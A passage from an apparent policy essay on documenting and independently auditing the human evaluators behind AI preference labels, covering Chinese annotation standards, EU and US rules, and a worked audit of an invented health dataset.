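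Developers also want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic gave that reason, in nearly the same words, for 27 of the 100 criteria, and Google argued that details about training data could help people poison it. Both concerns are reasonable for some of the record. A rival could copy a long guide to difficult cases, and a saboteur who knew the check items would pass them. It is much harder to see how anyone could exploit an agreement rate, an hourly wage or the number of ratings per item. OpenAI and Anthropic both published agreement rates in 2022 and still became two of the most valuable AI companies. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers disclose sensitive details privately to auditors.

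A developer that has to publish its agreement rate has a new reason to delete split votes, as in the invented dataset, so the record should give every rate before and after exclusions. Companies can game scoring systems too. Under the Index's rules, a company can earn the point for working conditions by stating that it does not know what they are. This rule can help show where information gets lost, but it gives a company that never asked its supplier about wages the same credit as one that published them. Wan and colleagues also note that almost every IBM disclosure follows the format of the sample answers they had supplied. A shared format makes reports easier to compare, but a company can learn to follow it without changing how it works.

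A weaker objection is that this documentation takes too much time and money. One company told the Index researchers that its team was too busy to prepare a report, and those that took part had four weeks, with extensions of up to two weeks, to cover all 100 criteria. A record of evaluators is much smaller. The payment system already holds the number of people and their wages, and the labelling software holds the times, the choices and usually the version of the guide. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* describes releasing facts about models and datasets in a machine-readable format, so that documents people once wrote by hand can be generated instantly. Repeats and extra ratings cost money, but a developer needs them to check its own data, whether or not it publishes the results.

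The most serious problem is that a record can describe a careful process that did not work. Anthropic's contract requires suppliers of crowd work to meet minimum standards for wellbeing and to "consider implementing best practices", but these terms only show what Anthropic asked for, not whether a contractor reading accounts of self-harm ever got a break. A developer could also recruit widely, pay well, train everyone and report high self-consistency, and its evaluators might still all prefer the longer answer.

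A good record should therefore include results as well as procedures. For the invented dataset, the developer might report that doctors rechecked 200 of the pairs on which all three evaluators had agreed and overturned 14 of the verdicts, an error rate of 7%, give or take 3.5 points. The developer might also report that evaluators chose a padded version of an answer over the unpadded one 58% of the time, and that it rewrote the guide as a result. Such results are harder to fake than a description of good intentions, because someone else could test the numbers. But the developer still chooses the doctors, draws the sample and decides whether to publish an embarrassing result.

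## Outside audits, technical standards and law

Outsiders can check a developer's records about its evaluators against the labels only if a law, a contract or the developer gives them access. China has a national standard for labeling of this kind, while European and American rules mostly mention it only incidentally.

### China's rules for evaluators

Article 8 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires companies that offer generative AI to the mainland public to write "clear, specific, and feasible tagging rules" for the people who label their data, train those labellers and spot-check their work. Article 19 requires the companies to explain their labelling rules to inspectors. Regulators can warn a company that breaks the measures, order it to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspend its service.

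The Standardization Administration of China's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (GB/T 45674-2025) took effect on November 1, 2025. It covers preference labels, which it defines as scores or rankings that annotators give, according to preference, to different answers to the same prompt.

The standard divides the work among four roles. Executors label the data, reviewers check the labels, arbitrators decide when executors disagree, and supervisors inspect everyone's work by sampling it. A project then follows these steps:

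1. **Training.** Annotators learn the labelling rules, the software, how to check quality and how to recognise typical safety risks.
2. **Testing.** They take a test on the law, the rules, the software, risk recognition and data handling, and only those who pass may label. They retrain and retake the test periodically or when the rules change substantially.
3. **Assignment.** The organiser decides how many people each role needs, assigns them according to ability and keeps a record.
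4. **Checking.** People who did not work on a batch recheck a random sample of it, sometimes after software has screened the labels. A reviewer must also approve every safety label.

When someone corrects a label, the organiser must record the original and corrected labels, who made each one, and when. An auditor could use these records to see which evaluators get overruled, by whom and on what subjects.

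If more than 5% of a batch's safety labels fail, the organiser must discard the batch. In a batch with 1,000 safety labels, a 51st failure would waste everyone's work, so a reviewer who has found 50 has a strong reason to pass the next doubtful label.

The standard also recommends that at least 3% of all labels concern safety, with at least 200 for each kind of risk. Its companion standard lists 31 kinds, so the minimum is 6,200 labels. The 3% target exceeds that minimum only in datasets of more than about 207,000 items, and a project with 10,000 items would have to devote 62% of them to safety.

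GB/T 45674-2025 sets no measure of self-consistency or inter-rater agreement. The labelling rules must include quality indicators, but the organiser chooses them. A project could follow every step without showing an evaluator the same item twice. When evaluators disagree, arbitration either replaces their votes with one person's verdict or removes the item. The organiser must keep the arbitration record, so an inspector could recover the dispute, but the disagreement would not appear in the reward model's training data.

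The Standardization Administration of China's draft *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2024) illustrated a preference label with a traveller's question about Beijing. The good answer ran to several paragraphs and the bad one was two bland but accurate sentences, so an evaluator could easily have concluded that longer is better. The final version probably improved the guidance by replacing the bad answer with one that tells the traveller to visit Nanjing instead.

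Other changes weakened the checks. The draft barred anyone from holding two roles in the same task, whereas the final version only stops people from reviewing labels in a task where they are also labelling. The draft also had assessors pick annotators at random and test their understanding through interviews and questions. Under the final version, assessors look at training materials, test records and software logs, so they can establish that everyone passed a test but not whether anyone understood the rules.

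GB/T 45674-2025 is a recommended standard, as the compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions notes, so it does not bind companies by itself, though it may still carry weight with regulators. The companion standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), repeats the main rules on training, testing and separate reviewers, and supports the registration of services that can influence public opinion. In its *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024), SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, said standards of this kind were highly likely to become mandatory.

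It is less clear how closely companies follow the standards. *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, cites the rush to release new models as a reason for doubt. It adds that China has often waited months to publish the full text of such standards.

### What counts as safe

In the introduction to its translation of the draft by the Standardization Administration of China, CSET explains that safety here includes "censorship of content that criticizes Communist Party rule" as well as the prevention of physical harm and disinformation. The final version refers to the list of 31 risks in the companion standard. Many of these would concern developers in any country, such as discrimination, breaches of privacy and advice that contradicts basic science. The list also includes harming the national image and inciting people to overthrow the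 socialist system.

Training, testing and review make evaluators better at applying a guide, whether or not the guide is a good one. Suppose a user asks why a government policy failed, and evaluators compare a frank answer with an evasive one. If the guide treats criticism of the government as a risk, well-trained evaluators will choose the evasive answer every time. Their self-consistency and agreement will both be 100%, and the reward model will learn the rule quickly, and more effectively than it would from careless evaluators.

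This project would therefore get top marks in an audit that only checks whether labels match the instructions. To be useful to the public, an audit must also disclose what the instructions require on contested subjects.

### What European rules cover

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document how they made them. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a form for this. Providers use it to describe how they obtained and selected their data, including "methods and resources used to annotate data", and any measures they took against identifiable biases in the training data. They also describe the training process, and the form's sample answer for this entry includes a model trained on "a dataset of human preferences".

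These words clearly cover preference labels, but they do not require much detail. The recommended length for the entry on obtaining and selecting data is 300 words, which must also cover web data, licensed data and synthetic data, so a provider might write one sentence about evaluators. No entry requires an agreement rate, a repeat test, pay or the number of people who rated each item. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* welcomed the mention of annotation but asked for more information about the labour involved.

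The public does not see the form unless the provider chooses to publish it. The EU's AI Office can request the annotation entry, on its own initiative or for a national authority, but it must give a legal basis and ask only for what it strictly needs. Officials must keep the answer confidential. Companies that build products on the model receive the entry on how the provider cleaned and filtered its data, but not the one on annotation. For the invented health dataset, such a company might learn that the provider removed 400 pairs, but not who rated them.

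Signatories must keep each version of the documentation for ten years after releasing the model, which would help anyone investigating a past change. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

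Article 10 of the AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *EU AI Act Training Data*, a guide from the annotation company Humans in the Loop, explains that the article covers annotation, labelling and the examination of data for bias. The requirements are due to apply to most of these systems from December 2, 2027. An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk merely because millions of people ask it for advice.

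### What American rules cover

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets out what US federal agencies must require of companies that sell them language models. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing. The models must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and an agency can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation.

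The memo has no provision on evaluators, preference labels or human feedback in training. It requires a way for users to send feedback, but only to report bad outputs. Agencies must ask for the model's usage policy, its user guides and a system card or similar summary, which usually gives little information about evaluators.

An agency that wants more information can ask about "Pre-Training and Post-Training Activities" that affect accuracy, and about any training or development outside the United States. The second request could reveal that people in Kenya or the Philippines rated the answers, but it would not show how well they rated them. The memo also discourages agencies from demanding sensitive technical data.

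The rule on neutrality has a more basic gap, because it covers only intentional bias. It says developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless users ask for them or can readily see them. A model can also acquire a political tilt unintentionally, for instance from a screening test that favours candidates who agree with the researchers. An agency could detect the tilt by testing the model's answers, but it could not trace the cause from the documents it is entitled to.

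A commentary in Lawfare criticises the memo for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for exempting existing contracts. The first criticism is fair, but the second is slightly too strong, because under the memo agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) has since applied the memo to the department's purchasing. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the government renews it.

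The US standards agency, NIST, has also published guidance on generative AI. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, describe it as a companion to a framework "intended for voluntary use". The guidance gives outsiders no right to see the labels that evaluators produce.

State laws on the most advanced models are binding but concentrate on catastrophic risks. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the law's main duties: publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send the state assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. None of these duties mentions human feedback. An earlier California law may come closer to covering it. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53*, that law requires developers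 to post "documentation regarding the data used by the developer to train" their systems, and preference labels are training data.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires safety frameworks and incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls this the first such requirement in any state. The audits will probably cover human evaluators only where a developer relies on human feedback as a safety measure.

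### How an independent audit would work

China's standard requires a random sample of the labels to be rechecked, but the checkers can work for the same organiser. None of the rules described above requires someone independent to label the data again. The invented health dataset illustrates how such an audit could work. It contains 10,000 pairs of answers, and the developer deleted another 400 pairs that were disputed. The 120 evaluators spent a median of 70 seconds on a pair.

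The auditor gets the complete log, including the deleted pairs, and chooses 400 pairs at random. If the developer chose them, it could leave out embarrassing cases. The developer should not learn which pairs were chosen until the audit is over.

The auditor recruits six people with no connection to the developer to judge every pair again. They use the guide that applied when the pairs were first labeled and don't see the original labels. The auditor then measures how often one of the six, picked at random for each pair, matches the majority of the other five.

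Suppose the new people match the majority 78% of the time and the original labels match it 70% of the time. The eight-point gap is larger than its margin of error of about six points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The fair benchmark for the original labels is 78% rather than 100%, because even careful people disagree.

To find out whether haste caused the gap, the auditor could give another new group only 70 seconds per pair. If its match rate also falls to about 70%, the original evaluators probably needed more time rather than more skill. At three minutes per pair, the main exercise takes 120 hours of work, which a large developer could easily pay for.

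A new panel may share the original evaluators' blind spots, so doctors should also check some of the same pairs, including ones everyone agreed on.

The auditor should repeat the developer's consistency tests. The developer reported that evaluators gave the same answer both times on 81% of 240 repeats. The auditor first recalculates this figure from the log, then gives the original evaluators 500 new repeats after a gap of at least a week. If consistency falls to 74%, the implied error rate rises from about 11% to 15%. The developer's figure may have been higher because it showed the repeats so soon that evaluators remembered their answers. The auditor should also recalculate the agreement rate with the 400 deleted pairs restored.

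An auditor needs every version of the evaluators' instructions and any clarifications that managers sent by chat, because a casual message can change more labels than a formal revision. The auditor also needs contractor records of pay, time and dismissals, which show what the project rewarded in practice, and should interview some evaluators without a manager present.

The auditor could ask doctors to check labels on medical facts from the 30 people whom the developer dismissed for low agreement and from the people who stayed. If both groups were right equally often, the developer probably removed the 30 because their tastes differed from those of other evaluators rather than because they made more mistakes.

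**Trace one policy change into the labels.** The developer changed its guide after 6,500 pairs. The new version told evaluators that an unsafe answer always loses. Doctors could find 150 pairs from before the change and 150 from after it in which exactly one answer was unsafe. Suppose the results were as follows:

| Labels | Unsafe answer won | Reward gap in favour of the safe answer |
|---|---|---|
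| Before the change | 30% | 0.85 |
| After the change | 18% | 1.52 |
| Whole dataset | 26% | 1.06 |

The new rule seems to have worked, since the 12-point fall is larger than the margin of error, about ten points. But evaluators still broke the rule in 18% of cases, perhaps because they did not recognise the danger. The whole dataset has improved much less, because nearly two thirds of its labels came from the old guide. A reward model trained on all of it would learn a policy that the developer believes it has abandoned. Rating the older pairs again would help more than revising the guide again.

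The prompts may also have changed between the two periods, so the auditor should have current evaluators label some old pairs under each version of the guide. The auditor can also score the same pairs with reward models from before and after the change, to see whether the difference in the labels also appears in the scores used for training.

### Access, and who could demand it

Much of the evidence belongs to the companies that supply the evaluators, so the developer's permission may not be enough.

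| Check | What the auditor needs | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| New ratings | Prompts, answers, labels and deleted pairs | Developer |
| Repeat tests | Evaluator numbers and some of the original people | Supplier |
| Instructions | Every dated guide, plus later clarifications | Both |
| Working conditions | Pay, time, failed check items and dismissals | Supplier |
| Policy change | Labels and reward models from before and after | Developer |

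A developer can prepare for an outside audit by writing audit rights into its contract with the supplier. The contract should also free evaluators from their non-disclosure agreements when they speak to an auditor. The audit has to happen fairly soon after the evaluators' work, because contractors leave and suppliers lose touch with them.

Chinese regulators have the clearest power to demand such evidence. Article 19 of the Chinese central government's measures covers labelling rules and "necessary technical, data, and other supports and assistance". In Europe, signatories to the European Commission's code agree to give the AI Office the parts of their documentation it requests, or "any additional information" it needs for its tasks under the AI Act. That could include a label log if the Office showed that it needed one. A US agency or a large business customer can make access a condition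 of a purchase, but the seller can decline the contract. Ordinary users and evaluators have no comparable power under these rules.

An auditor whom the developer selects and pays has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning auditors from an approved list and charging developers a standard fee.

### The case against mandatory audits

Privacy is a serious obstacle to outside audits. On projects such as OpenAI's Project Lily, evaluators read real conversations, and an audit would expose those conversations to another group of strangers. Removing names does not help much when someone has described an unusual illness or a family dispute. An auditor could work on the developer's own systems, export only totals and exclude the most sensitive conversations. However, the excluded conversations may be the ones in which a bad answer does the most harm.

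Critics could also argue that regulators should test the finished model instead of examining its training. If a chatbot recommends petroleum jelly for removing a tick, users suffer the same harm whether the cause was an evaluator, a faulty rubric or an AI judge. Testing the model's answers covers errors from all three sources without requiring access to confidential records. This argument is convincing for deciding whether a model is fit to release.

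But testing answers is a poor way to find the cause of a problem. A developer that sees unsafe advice might add more evaluators when the cause is 6,500 labels based on an old guide. Such tests also cannot show that a developer dismissed people for holding minority views. Even a detailed audit of a model's emotional style, such as the one Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, cannot establish where the style came from. It makes sense to test answers routinely, inspect the labels when those tests reveal a problem, and occasionally conduct random audits so that developers keep their records in order.

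Nobody has established what audit result should count as a failure. A legal minimum for agreement or self-consistency would encourage developers to choose easy pairs and delete disputed ones. Until better evidence links these measures to the quality of trained models, auditors should publish their findings without a pass mark.

The most worrying objection is that a government that can inspect the instructions can also press a developer to change them. In China, the state already defines which answers count as unsafe. The American memo leaves agencies to judge whether a model is ideologically neutral, and a company that depends on federal contracts may change its instructions to avoid a dispute.

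Restricting auditors to facts and procedures would limit this power. They could report that doctors overturned 7% of unanimous verdicts, or that evaluators ignored a safety rule in 18% of cases, without ruling on whether the chatbot should be frank or tactful. Auditors should still publish the rules on contested subjects and any changes that officials requested. Developers will object that publication helps people get around their safeguards, and they will be right about some rules, such as those on weapons. Secrecy is much harder to justify for rules about how a chatbot should discuss the government.
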